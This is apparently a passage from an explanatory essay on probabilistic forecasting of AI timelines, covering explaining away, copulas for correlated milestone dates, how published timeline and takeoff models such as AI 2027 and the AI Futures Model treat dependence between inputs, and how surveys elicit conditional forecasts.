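S and I are independent, so as long as nobody knows whether AGI will arrive by 2032, learning one gives no information about the other. The arrival of AGI changes this. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, AGI arrives by 2032 in 300. S and I are both true in 75 of these, only S in 165 and only I in 60. So

P(I | C) = (75 + 60) / 300 = 0.45

and AGI has raised the probability of I from 0.25 to 0.45. It has also raised S from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose the forecaster now learns that S is true. That leaves 240 futures, and I is true in 75 of them:

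P(I | C, S) = 75 / 240 = 0.31

Scaling explains AGI well enough that there is less reason to believe in new ideas. This pattern, when two independent causes become negatively correlated once someone sees their common effect, is called explaining away. The probability of I does not fall all the way back to 0.25, because AGI by 2032 is more likely with both factors than with scaling alone.

If the forecaster learns instead that S is false, I becomes certain, because the table gives AGI no chance when both factors are absent. Replacing that zero with a leak of 0.02 would barely change the forecast for C, but it would lower the probability of I from 1 to 0.87.

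Explaining away can also travel along a chain of arrows. In Henrion and Druzdzel's example, Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may have a cold or be allergic to a cat. With their numbers, the probability of a cold is 0.52. Harry then notices paw prints, which suggest a cat, and the probability of a cold falls to about 0.27. When he hears a dog bark in the next room, the probability rises to 0.44, because the dog could have left the paw prints.

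In the AGI example, no arrow connects A and I, and learning whether A came true leaves the probability of I at 0.25 as long as C is unknown. Once we know that AGI arrived by 2032, the probability of I is 0.45, and learning about A changes it. If A came true by the end of 2028, S becomes more likely and the probability of I falls to 0.37. If A failed, the probability of S falls from 0.8 to 0.53 and the probability of I rises to 0.63.

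The effect can be something other than AGI, and Charniak points out that indirect evidence of the effect is enough. Suppose a new model's test scores jump unexpectedly. A larger training run or a new method could have caused the jump. Learning that the run used ten times the usual compute makes a new method less likely, even if the two causes were independent before the scores were known.

Two causes of one effect can also support each other. Henrion and Druzdzel give the exact condition for independent causes. Once C has happened, learning S lowers the probability of I if

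P(C | both) × P(C | neither) < P(C | S only) × P(C | I only)

In the example, the left side is 0.75 × 0 = 0 and the right side is 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22. If the left side is larger, learning that one cause is present makes the other more likely. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel, 2013) describes explaining away as the most common pattern but also allows for this reverse case, which arises when the effect needs both causes, as a fire needs fuel and a spark.

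Suppose new ideas lead to AGI only if compute also keeps growing. Say the probability is 0.5 for continued compute growth and 0.25 for new ideas, and the probability of AGI is 0.6 with both and 0.05 otherwise. If AGI arrives, the probability of new ideas rises to 0.68, and learning that compute kept growing raises it to 0.80. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether two factors are alternatives or are needed together before using evidence about one to update the probability of the other.

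S and I were only assumed to be independent. If models that scale well help researchers find new ideas, S makes I more likely even before anyone knows about C. In that case, the forecaster adds an arrow from S to I and gives I two probabilities instead of one.

### Correlated dates and the Gaussian copula

Many forecasts give a distribution over dates, for example a 10% chance by 2029, 50% by 2034 and 90% by 2060. To fit these into a network of yes-or-no variables, the forecaster must choose cut-off dates and discard the rest of the distribution. A copula keeps each distribution whole. It is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution with a chosen pattern of dependence, and it works with percentiles. In this example, 2034 is the 50th percentile because the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by then.

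Sklar's theorem states that every joint distribution consists of its marginals and a copula, which describes how the variables depend on each other. The marginals don't determine the copula. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) points out that different copulas with the same marginals give different probabilities to whole sequences of events.

The Gaussian copula borrows its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, explain how to use it with an expert's own judgements. For AI milestones, the procedure is as follows:

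1. Write down a distribution over dates for each milestone.
2. Choose a rank correlation for each pair of milestones.
3. Convert each rank correlation into r, the ordinary correlation for a normal distribution. The formula is r = 2 sin(π × Spearman's rho / 6) or r = sin(π × Kendall's tau / 2).
4. Draw one random number per milestone from normal distributions with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and these correlations.
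5. Convert each number into its percentile on the bell curve.
6. Look up the date at that percentile in the milestone's own distribution.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 several thousand times, and count how often the combination of interest occurs.

Spearman's rho is the correlation between the percentiles of two quantities. Kendall's tau compares two independent draws of the pair. It is the probability that both quantities move in the same direction from one draw to the other, minus the probability that they move in opposite directions. The two measures aren't interchangeable, because a value of 0.5 converts to r = 0.52 for Spearman and r = 0.71 for Kendall.

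Rank correlations suit timelines because AGI forecasts often have a long tail of late dates, and a few draws in the 2100s could dominate an ordinary correlation. Ruppert (2011), in the textbook chapter *Copulas*, shows that rank correlations depend only on the copula and not on the marginals. They are therefore the same whether the forecaster counts in years or in logarithms of years.

Ten milestones have 45 pairs, which is a lot of correlations to choose. The one-factor form replaces them all with a single shared unknown, Z:

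X_i = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × e_i

Here X_i is the random number for milestone i in step 4, Z is the same for every milestone, and e_i belongs to milestone i alone. Z and all the e_i are independent draws from the bell curve. Any two of the X_i then have the correlation ρ. A higher Z pushes every milestone later. Given Z, the milestones are independent, so the one-factor copula is a mixture of infinitely many scenarios, from very fast progress to very slow. If some milestones depend on the shared unknown more than others, each can have its own ρ_i, and the correlation between milestones i and j is then √(ρ_i × ρ_j).

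Suppose ρ is 0.6. The probability that two milestones both arrive before their medians is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π = 0.35

and for three milestones it is

1/8 + 3 arcsin(ρ) / 4π = 0.28

with the angles in radians. Independence would give 0.25 and 0.125. So if the first milestone comes early, the second has a probability of 0.70 of doing the same, and if both do, the third has a probability of 0.79. The marginal distributions over dates can have any shape, because the calculation uses only the medians.

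In a small test by Clemen and Reilly, business students misjudged correlations by about 0.25 on average. An error of that size would put ρ at 0.35 or 0.85, and the probability that all three milestones come early at 0.21 or 0.37. Even the lower probability is much closer to the truth than the one obtained by assuming independence.

Clemen and Reilly tried the same thing on an invented airline deciding whether to buy a used aircraft. They raised each of four correlations by 0.25, lowered it by 0.25 or left it unchanged, which gave 81 combinations. In half of the usable combinations, the average profit was within 7% of the original figure. Five combinations were unusable because their correlations contradicted one another. For example, if milestones 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, and so do milestones 2 and 3, then milestones 1 and 3 must have a correlation of at least 0.28. The one-factor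 form avoids such contradictions.

In the airline example, assuming independence made the profit look more uncertain than it was, with a standard deviation of about $23,600 instead of $20,200, because some of the correlations were negative. The assumption usually has the opposite effect when someone adds up the lengths of several stages of AI progress. If the stages tend to be slow together or fast together, assuming independence makes the final date look too certain.

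### Extreme dates and impossible orders

A Gaussian copula weakens the dependence between milestones at extreme dates. Suppose ρ = 0.6 and one milestone arrives by a date that the forecaster gave it only a 5% chance of meeting. The probability that a second milestone also arrives by its own 5% date is 0.31. This probability falls to 0.19 for 1% dates and 0.09 for 0.1% dates. Ruppert notes that for every Gaussian copula with a correlation below 1, it goes to zero as the dates become more extreme.

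A Gaussian copula poorly describes a world where AI speeds up its own development and every milestone arrives extremely early. A t-copula handles this better because it adds a second shared unknown, a random multiplier that stretches all the draws at once. With the same correlation and four degrees of freedom (a setting that controls how heavy the tails are), the probability of a second very early arrival, given a first, levels off at about 0.31. But a t-copula links very late dates just as strongly as very early ones, which a forecaster may not want. The Gaussian copula's weakness matters less if the forecast goes no further into the tail than the 5th or 10th percentile. Even at the 5th percentile, it makes a second early arrival about six times as likely as independence would.

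Copulas can also produce dates in an impossible order. AGI as defined here must be able to do long software projects, so it can't arrive before AI that does them. Suppose both dates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of four years, and the medians are 2030 for the software milestone and 2034 for AGI. With a correlation of 0.6, AGI comes first in about 13% of the draws. The forecaster can avoid this by giving one distribution to the software date and another to the gap between the milestones, which is never negative, and correlating the date with the gap.

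### Matching the structure to the question

Clemen and Reilly recommend conditional probabilities when an expert understands how the causes work, especially if each variable has only a few possible values. S and I fit that description fairly well. They see copulas as a complement, useful when the expert can judge how strongly quantities are related but has no clear causal explanation. *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices*, a guide by the risk-analysis software vendor Vose Software, also warns that a rank correlation ignores causes. It recommends running the model once with the chosen correlation and once with zero, then modeling the dependence more carefully if the results differ a lot.

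Sometimes a model can link two quantities by using the same sampled input to calculate both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) samples its inputs independently in its simulation, but uses each draw for the growth of research staff in both of the ratios it calculates. This links the ratios without anyone having to choose a correlation.

A two-scenario mixture and a copula can give the same probability for a pair of events but handle new evidence differently. In the mixture from the earlier example, A and C both come true with probability 0.21, and a Gaussian copula with a correlation of about 0.42 gives the same figure. In the mixture, proof that S is true would make A and C independent. The copula has no variable for S, so it can't represent that proof. If a forecaster expects to learn about scaling or ideas directly, from experiments or published methods, the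 structure should include those factors as explicit variables.

A forecaster can also combine these structures by keeping S and I as a small network, giving each milestone a distribution over dates in each of the four worlds, and joining the dates within each world with a one-factor copula. The copula covers the dependence that remains once S and I are known, for example because progress may be fast or slow in a world where scaling works.

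## How published timeline models treat dependence

A quantitative timeline model calculates a date from uncertain inputs, such as how fast compute grows and how much of it AGI needs. The modeller can make milestone dates depend on each other by correlating these inputs, for instance with a copula. But milestone dates also depend on each other when they share an input, even if the modeller draws every input independently. Readers easily miss this dependence because a list of assumptions doesn't show it as a correlation.

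### Cotra's anchors and Davidson's simulation

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast based on "biological anchors". She estimated how much compute it would take to train something comparable to the human brain, and when developers could afford it. Better algorithms do more with the same hardware, so she converted algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute. Forecasters call the combined quantity effective compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives her median as 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

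Cotra's forecast is a weighted mixture of scenarios, each based on a different biological comparison, or anchor. But all the scenarios share her assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms. Suppose three anchors require 3, 6 and 9 tenfold increases in effective compute from today's level. If each tenfold increase takes two years, developers reach the anchors in 6, 12 and 18 years. If each takes three years, they reach them in 9, 18 and 27. Weighting the anchors reduces the effect of a bad biological comparison, but not of a bad growth projection, which shifts every date in the same direction.

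Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) kept Cotra's way of estimating how much compute AGI needs and added the automation of research. Davidson divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of them than to do 20% of them. As AI takes over more tasks, software improves faster, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over still more. The growth rate of effective compute thus determines both when automation begins and how long the rest of it takes. Simulation runs with fast growth tend to have an early start and a short takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating research to far exceeding human ability.

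The research organisation Epoch AI programmed the model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a main analysis that summarises 10,000 sets of parameter values, and a second that repeats it with a more aggressive distribution for the compute needed to automate everything. It is unclear from this description whether Davidson also correlated the inputs, but the link through effective compute exists either way.

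Davidson's own parameter settings gave AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Drawing 10,000 samples could not have prevented this error, because every sample came from the same mistaken ranges.

GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, links investment to AI progress instead of treating it as a separate assumption. Epoch AI describes the model's core as an automation feedback loop, in which investment pays for the compute that makes AI more capable. With its median parameters, GATE gives AGI in 2034. A forecaster who uses such a model shouldn't treat "investment keeps growing" and "AI keeps improving" as independent, because each partly causes the other.

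### What independent draws do to the spread

Davidson's analysis is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the outcomes is the forecast's uncertainty. If stages tend to be slow or fast together but the simulation draws their lengths independently, the forecast will be too certain.

An invented example has two stages: the time until AI automates coding, and the time from then until superintelligence. Each stage is equally likely to last 2 or 6 years. In the linked case, the second stage has an 80% chance of lasting as long as the first, which is a correlation of 0.6.

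| Total time | Probability if independent | Probability if linked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 8 years | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 12 years | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The average is 8 years in both cases, and so is the median. But independent draws put the chance of superintelligence within 4 years at 25% when it should be 40%, and they understate the slow outcome by just as much. The general formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

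Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2ρ × SD(X) × SD(Y)

where ρ is the correlation. Here each stage has a standard deviation of 2 years, so the total has one of 2.8 years without the link and 3.6 years with it. The error grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten equally uncertain stages, all correlated at 0.6, the true standard deviation is about 2.5 times the one that independent draws would give. Oracle includes a similar demonstration in the manual for its simulation software, where the standard deviation becomes much higher once the user enters the correlations.

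The error reverses, as in the airline example, when the links between inputs make their effects partly cancel.

### The AI 2027 simulation

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, says in episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026) that the group tried to write down what it considered most likely on the high-level questions, and then had to fill in many details that were each unlikely.

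The scenario drew on a forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AGI company can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the forecast used the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, here 80%, where length is the time the task takes people. The simulation extended the trend in time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder, and it shortened the forecast time to account for AI speeding up research along the way. A second version started from a benchmark of research engineering and added the estimated time for AI to get from there to real work.

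The time-horizon version was partly a mixture of growth scenarios. It gave 45% weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon was easier than the last, 10% to slower-than-exponential growth, and the remaining 45% to exponential growth. The same growth shape applied to all the later doublings in a run, so it was a common factor for them.

*AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, by uvafan, does not link timelines to takeoff. Users run the two forecasts as separate programs, each with its own parameters. The programs produce a distribution of dates and a distribution of takeoff speeds, but users can't tell from these whether early superhuman coders tend to bring fast takeoffs.

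In the takeoff program, a single parameter for diminishing returns to research linked several stages. The forecasters inferred it crudely from their guess about the first stage, the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. If that guess was too optimistic, so were some of their guesses about later stages.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the timelines simulation. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and later published a detailed reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

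One of the objections was about inputs that the simulation treated as separate although they belong together. If the first doubling takes t₁ months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, all the doublings together take

t₁ + t₁d + t₁d² + … = t₁ / (1 − d)

when d is below 1. The horizon becomes infinite at that point. With d = 0.9, the value in the original model, and a first doubling of 5 months, this happens after 50 months. The current horizon does not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference whether today's AI can handle tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

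If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about 1,000 hours, and AI research assistants don't speed up progress, getting there from a horizon of 15 minutes takes 12 doublings, or 36 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds takes about 36 more doublings, but these add only 14 months.

The reply to titotal is that anyone who lowers the horizon should also lengthen the doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, and so on its current horizon. If a doubling takes 5 months at a 15-minute horizon, doublings must have taken longer at every shorter horizon. By the same rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take more than 18 years, and getting back to 15 minutes would take about 180 years.

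Lifland had already conceded much of this to another critic, Peter Johnson. He said that he would have given aggressive faster-than-exponential growth a much lower chance if the horizon had been lower, and that the simulation in effect hard-coded the growth parameters to the current horizon. As a Bayesian network, the model lacked an arrow from the horizon to the shape of growth. This omission matters when someone tests other starting points or enters a newer measurement, because the horizon then differs from the value the forecasters had in mind. For example, after four doublings, from 15 minutes to 4 hours, the next doubling should take about 3.3 months under the model's own assumptions. A user who left the doubling time at 5 months would get a date that is too late.

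titotal also thought that 45% was too much weight for faster-than-exponential growth. Lifland now thinks it was too little. His main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and exponential growth never gets to infinity. He adds that very long tasks depend mostly on planning and on noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should be easier. The first argument assumes that a task's length is the time a person needs for it. Someone who uses "horizon" for the intrinsic difficulty of a task, such as its number of steps, has no reason to expect it ever to become infinite. Neither side gets much help from the data. The reply agrees that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 is only weak evidence, and that one can draw many different curves through the past measurements. The simulation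 gave weight to three families of curves, so its spread left out the chance that the right curve belonged to none of them.

Extending the model backwards exposed a bug. The forecasters had estimated that AI was making research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway between the two, the program used a speedup of 3.06. Lifland had meant it to interpolate only the part of the speedup above 1, which gives 1.87. The published version also implied that AI had slowed research in the past. Fixing the bug made the median arrival date for the superhuman coder nine months later.

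The corrections that titotal and Johnson prompted, together with a few smaller ones of the group's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. titotal had concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. The group replied that people already make decisions that depend on AGI timelines, such as whether to start law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That may be so, but a reader in April 2025 who assumed the model's spread captured all the uncertainty would have been far too confident.

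### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced both programs in December 2025 with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. One run now goes all the way from today's AI to superintelligence:

1. The model extends the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to become an automated coder, able to replace a company's whole coding staff.
2. It calculates when developers reach that amount, given the growth of compute and staff and the help they get from AI in the meantime.
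3. Once coding is automated, progress depends increasingly on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. When AI matches the best human researcher in this, it is a superhuman AI researcher and can automate AI research completely.
4. From then on AI improves itself, up to artificial superintelligence. Here this means AI that is ahead of the best people by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

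The formulas stay the same throughout, so some inputs affect both the date of the automated coder and the speed of what follows.

| Input | Before coding is automated | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | More training and more experiments bring the automated coder closer | Progress can continue even if self-improvement fizzles out |
| How much a shortage of compute for experiments limits research | Limits the benefit of partly automated coding | Limits the benefit of fully automated coding |
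| How fast new ideas become harder to find | Slows the growth of software efficiency | Helps decide whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down |

The modellers also specified by hand that AI's coding ability and research taste tend to improve quickly or slowly together, so the model has both shared and correlated inputs.

To measure a fast takeoff, the model assumes that AI has fully automated research and that only its research taste improves, without extra compute. Each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research then takes b times as long as the one before. If b is below 1, progress keeps accelerating. With median parameters b is about 1.2, but it is below 1 in 38% of the simulations. It is below 0.7, roughly the value in the old takeoff program, in 17% of all simulations and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

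A forecaster who gave a superhuman coder in 2027 a 10% probability (an invented figure) and multiplied it by 17% would get a 1.7% chance of both an early coder and such a fast takeoff. Using the model's conditional probability of 35% instead gives 3.5%. People who plan for each danger separately would therefore underestimate the chance of facing both. The 35% reflects the shared inputs as well as the correlation, so it doesn't measure the correlation alone.

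Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the model, is not sure that the link goes this way. If AGI takes longer, much more compute will have accumulated by then, and the first methods to reach AGI may use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement. Takeoff could then be extremely fast because timelines were long. This second common factor has the opposite effect from the first, so the sign of the overall correlation depends on which is stronger. Kokotajlo also expects little evidence on takeoff speeds within a year and thinks arguments about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage.

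METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research taste as one skill, which has the same effect as assuming that they are perfectly correlated. This makes the model easier to understand, but its author regards it as a forecast of timelines only, because it has no separate phase in which superhuman taste speeds up research further.

### What the simulation leaves to judgement

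In his comments on the model, Kokotajlo describes another dependence between inputs. He prefers to assume that the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. Switching to exponential growth, with everything else fixed, delays his forecast for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. But he doubts that the other inputs should stay fixed. Someone who believes in exponential growth interprets time horizons differently and might also require a different horizon for an automated coder. If that person requires a shorter one, the two changes partly cancel, and changing only the growth assumption overstates its effect on the date.

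He also considers two explanations for the recent acceleration of the trend. It could be the start of faster-than-exponential growth, or it could come from companies increasing reinforcement learning from 2024 on at a pace they can't sustain. He leans towards the second, partly because other benchmarks also sped up, including some that nobody expects to grow faster than exponentially. Since either explanation could account for the acceleration, evidence for the second makes the first less likely, which is known as explaining away.

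The chain described above does not include the scaling factor S or the ideas factor I as explicit variables. Kokotajlo wonders whether to model new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the trend's slope, which would be one way to add I. He considers continual learning and learning from less data the two most plausible gaps in current methods, but he isn't convinced that automated research has to wait for either. Once research has sped up dramatically, he expects such paradigm shifts to follow soon. In his view, then, the ideas factor depends heavily on research feedback, and a forecaster who sampled the two independently would miss this dependence.

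Lifland and Kokotajlo both adjust the model's results by intuition. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He made his takeoff forecast faster, raising the chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, largely because the model omits the automation of hardware and of the wider economy. These adjustments change two marginal distributions but don't specify how the adjusted dates and takeoff speeds depend on each other, so a reader who wants a joint forecast has to use the unadjusted simulation or make a further assumption.

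### The revisions of December 2025 and 2026

With every parameter at its median and faster-than-exponential growth, the old time-horizon model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027. With exponential growth it gave September 2028. The new model gives December 2031, which is three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the larger difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
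|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments counts as an input to research | 1 year |

The largest item in the five-year change comes partly from the interpolation that titotal criticised and partly from the old model's assumption, which nobody had noticed, that software progress does not get harder as it goes on. The forecasters say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. Only about 0.6 of the five years comes from the 80% time horizon growing more slowly than they had expected.

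Every run of the old simulation shared these errors, so no correlation between its parameters would have revealed them. The new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date. A forecaster can allow for such errors by giving some weight to a model with a different structure. The AI Futures forecasters do this informally. Kokotajlo, for example, gives some weight to extrapolating AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy, which points to the early 2030s. But this method isn't independent of the others either, because revenue and time horizons both grow with compute.

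In January 2026, a correction to the new model moved its superhuman coder slightly later and made its takeoff a bit slower. Kokotajlo's own forecast, by contrast, moved earlier in 2026. His median for the superhuman coder was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and in December 2025 his median for the automated coder, a similar milestone, was 2030. By the first-quarter update of 2026, he had moved it to mid-2028, reversing most of the delay. In December he had listed observations that would make him expect AI sooner, among them benchmark trends that kept their pace and company revenue that grew fourfold or more in 2026.

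The link he doubts determines whether his takeoff forecast should move too. If coding ability and research taste do improve together, evidence of faster progress in coding should also raise the probability of a fast takeoff. If a fast takeoff depends mainly on how much compute has accumulated by the time coding is automated, earlier automation would lower that probability.

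## Asking forecasters and markets for linked forecasts, and scoring them

The AI Futures modellers chose how closely coding ability and research taste move together. Someone without a model can ask other people about such a link. Asking them only for the probabilities of A and C isn't enough, because two people can agree on both and still disagree sharply about how much A's success would change the probability of C.

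### Conditional questions

The simplest way to ask for a linked forecast is to ask how likely C is if A happens, and how likely it is if A doesn't. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes how the forecasting platform does this by joining two existing yes-or-no questions, the parent (A) and the child (C). In one early pair, forecasters gave a 56% chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the market, and a 44% chance if it did not. Metaculus later allowed child questions with a whole distribution as the answer, so a forecaster could give one range of AGI dates if A happens and another if it doesn't.

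As in the example with hypotheses A, B and C, the two conditional probabilities must average to the marginal:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

In the Alphabet pair, the overall probability must lie between 44% and 56%, and someone who gives Bing a 10% chance must put the overall probability at about 45%. If the numbers don't fit, at least one of them is wrong, but the forecaster can't tell which from this check.

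The wording of a conditional question should make clear whether the forecaster learns that the condition has been met or imagines someone bringing it about. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (generalists with an excellent forecasting record) answered conditional questions. One question supposed that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and asked for the probability that AI progress then becomes more than three times as fast. A respondent could imagine today's world with such an AI added to it, or could imagine learning that AI had reached this level by 2027. Learning this would also be evidence that current methods scale well, which should raise the probability of faster progress.

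A question writer can separate the two readings like this:

- "Suppose you learn at the end of 2028 that A has happened. What is your probability of C?"
- "Suppose a company trains a model narrowly to pass the test for A, and it passes. What is your probability of C?"

In the example, the answers are 0.42 and 0.30. Metaculus hopes conditional pairs will help people understand the impact of events and policy decisions, but it also suggests pairing questions that depend on a common factor. For those pairs, the gap between the two answers measures how informative the parent question's outcome is, not its impact.

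The condition can also cover two very different worlds. FRI asked people how their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI would change if no well-aligned AGI (one that reliably does what people intend) existed by 2070. Experts worried about AI raised their estimates to an average of 1.5 times the original, and sceptical superforecasters lowered theirs to 0.8 times. The superforecasters may have reasoned that a world without aligned AGI is probably a world without any AGI. A timeline question with the condition "no new paradigm by 2030" has the same problem, because the condition could mean that nobody needed one or that nobody found one.

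### FRI's conditional trees

That question comes from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough attempt so far to collect linked forecasts about AI. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network that leads through such events to the final outcome. The links need not be causal, and the interviewers did not ask whether they were.

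The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions that someone could later settle, then cut these to 13, mostly using snap judgements of about a minute per question. Eight sceptical superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question, and 11 concerned experts answered a few each. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%.

McCaslin and colleagues rated each question by its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. They express it as the percentage of uncertainty about the final outcome that the answer would remove. A question scores low if the event it asks about would barely change the forecast, or would change it a lot but almost certainly won't happen.

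Even a good indicator would score only a small percentage. In our example, learning A moves the probability of C from 0.30 to either 0.42 or 0.18, but removes only about 6% of the uncertainty about C, as measured by entropy, the usual measure in information theory. Even learning S would remove only 24%.

The best question for the superforecasters, scoring 6.3%, was whether AI would kill more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it and without an effective response. The best for the experts was the one about aligned AGI, at 14.7%. A popular Metaculus question, whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, scored 4.2% with the experts and 0.1% with the superforecasters. So the two groups disagree about how informative an early AGI would be, as well as about how likely the final outcome is.

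Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting platforms. This is suggestive, but the platforms don't choose questions for how informative they are, and one person's answers could dominate an average. One superforecaster gave an event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk a hundredfold if it happened, which put that event at the top of the 2030 list.

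Asking about indicators one at a time doesn't reveal how they overlap. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of the top four indicators. Each person estimated the probability of every combination, making the probabilities add up to 100%, and the risk of extinction if that combination occurred. A spreadsheet showed them the overall risk that their answers implied. They estimated that the risk would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four indicators came true, and 0.3 times as high if none did.

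In the earlier survey, the same four indicators had multiplied the risk by 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4 on average. Multiplying all four numbers together, as if the indicators were independent evidence, would turn a risk of 0.25% into an impossible probability of more than 300%. Extreme answers inflate two of the averages, but multiplying would be a mistake even without those answers, because the indicators are partly evidence of the same thing.

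The superforecasters often gave incoherent answers at first. A comparable mistake in our example would be to assign probabilities of 0.30 to AGI by 2032, 0.5 to A, and 0.7 to AGI given A. AGI and A together would then have a probability of 0.35, higher than AGI alone. The survey software caught such answers and asked the forecasters to revise them. The revised answers were coherent but not necessarily accurate, and McCaslin and colleagues say there is little evidence about whether people are good at conditional forecasts. Once the 2030 questions resolve, the researchers could ask the participants again and see whether they update as they said they would.

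### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the question. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. FRI's report first presented this as simply the probability of that scenario, but FRI changed the wording after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

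The correction matters to anyone who wants to combine these answers with conditional forecasts. A panelist could answer 23% because they are certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", or because they think there is a 23% chance that everyone will. Only in the second case is the 23% a probability that could be used as a scenario's weight in a mixture.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) covers a later wave, with questions about when AGI will arrive and what might enable or block it by 2040. A date for AGI is easy to misread if the forecaster gave it on the condition that AGI arrives at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving before 2100 and a median date of 2045 if it does. Their probability of AGI by 2045 is only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so their median date without the condition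 is later than 2045.

Conditional medians are also harder to check than conditional probabilities. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey of economists, AI company staff and three other groups, the median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Experts put growth at around 4% if AI progress is rapid. A mean growth forecast must equal the average of the mean forecasts for each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. Medians don't have to follow this rule, so readers can't calculate the probability of the rapid scenario from these two figures.

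### How well people judge dependence

Forecasters who have a date for each milestone can give a correlation instead of conditional probabilities. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing Dependence*, compared six ways of getting people to judge how two quantities are related. In their two experiments, asking for the correlation was the most accurate. People also found it easier than the other methods, and their answers varied less. They didn't contradict themselves, which was possible with some of the other methods. Training and familiarity with the quantities both helped somewhat.

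Clemen and colleagues also found that averaging the results of several methods can improve accuracy. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Methods*, add that averaging over several experts helps too, though each additional method or expert helps less.

For two AI milestones, a forecaster could combine two methods as follows:

1. State a correlation directly, say 0.6.
2. Answer a conditional question: "If the first milestone arrives before your median date for it, what is the probability that the second arrives before its own median date?" Say the answer is 0.8.
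3. Convert the answer q into a correlation for a Gaussian copula, with r = sin(π × (q − 0.5)). For 0.8 this gives 0.81.
4. Average the two correlations, which gives about 0.7.

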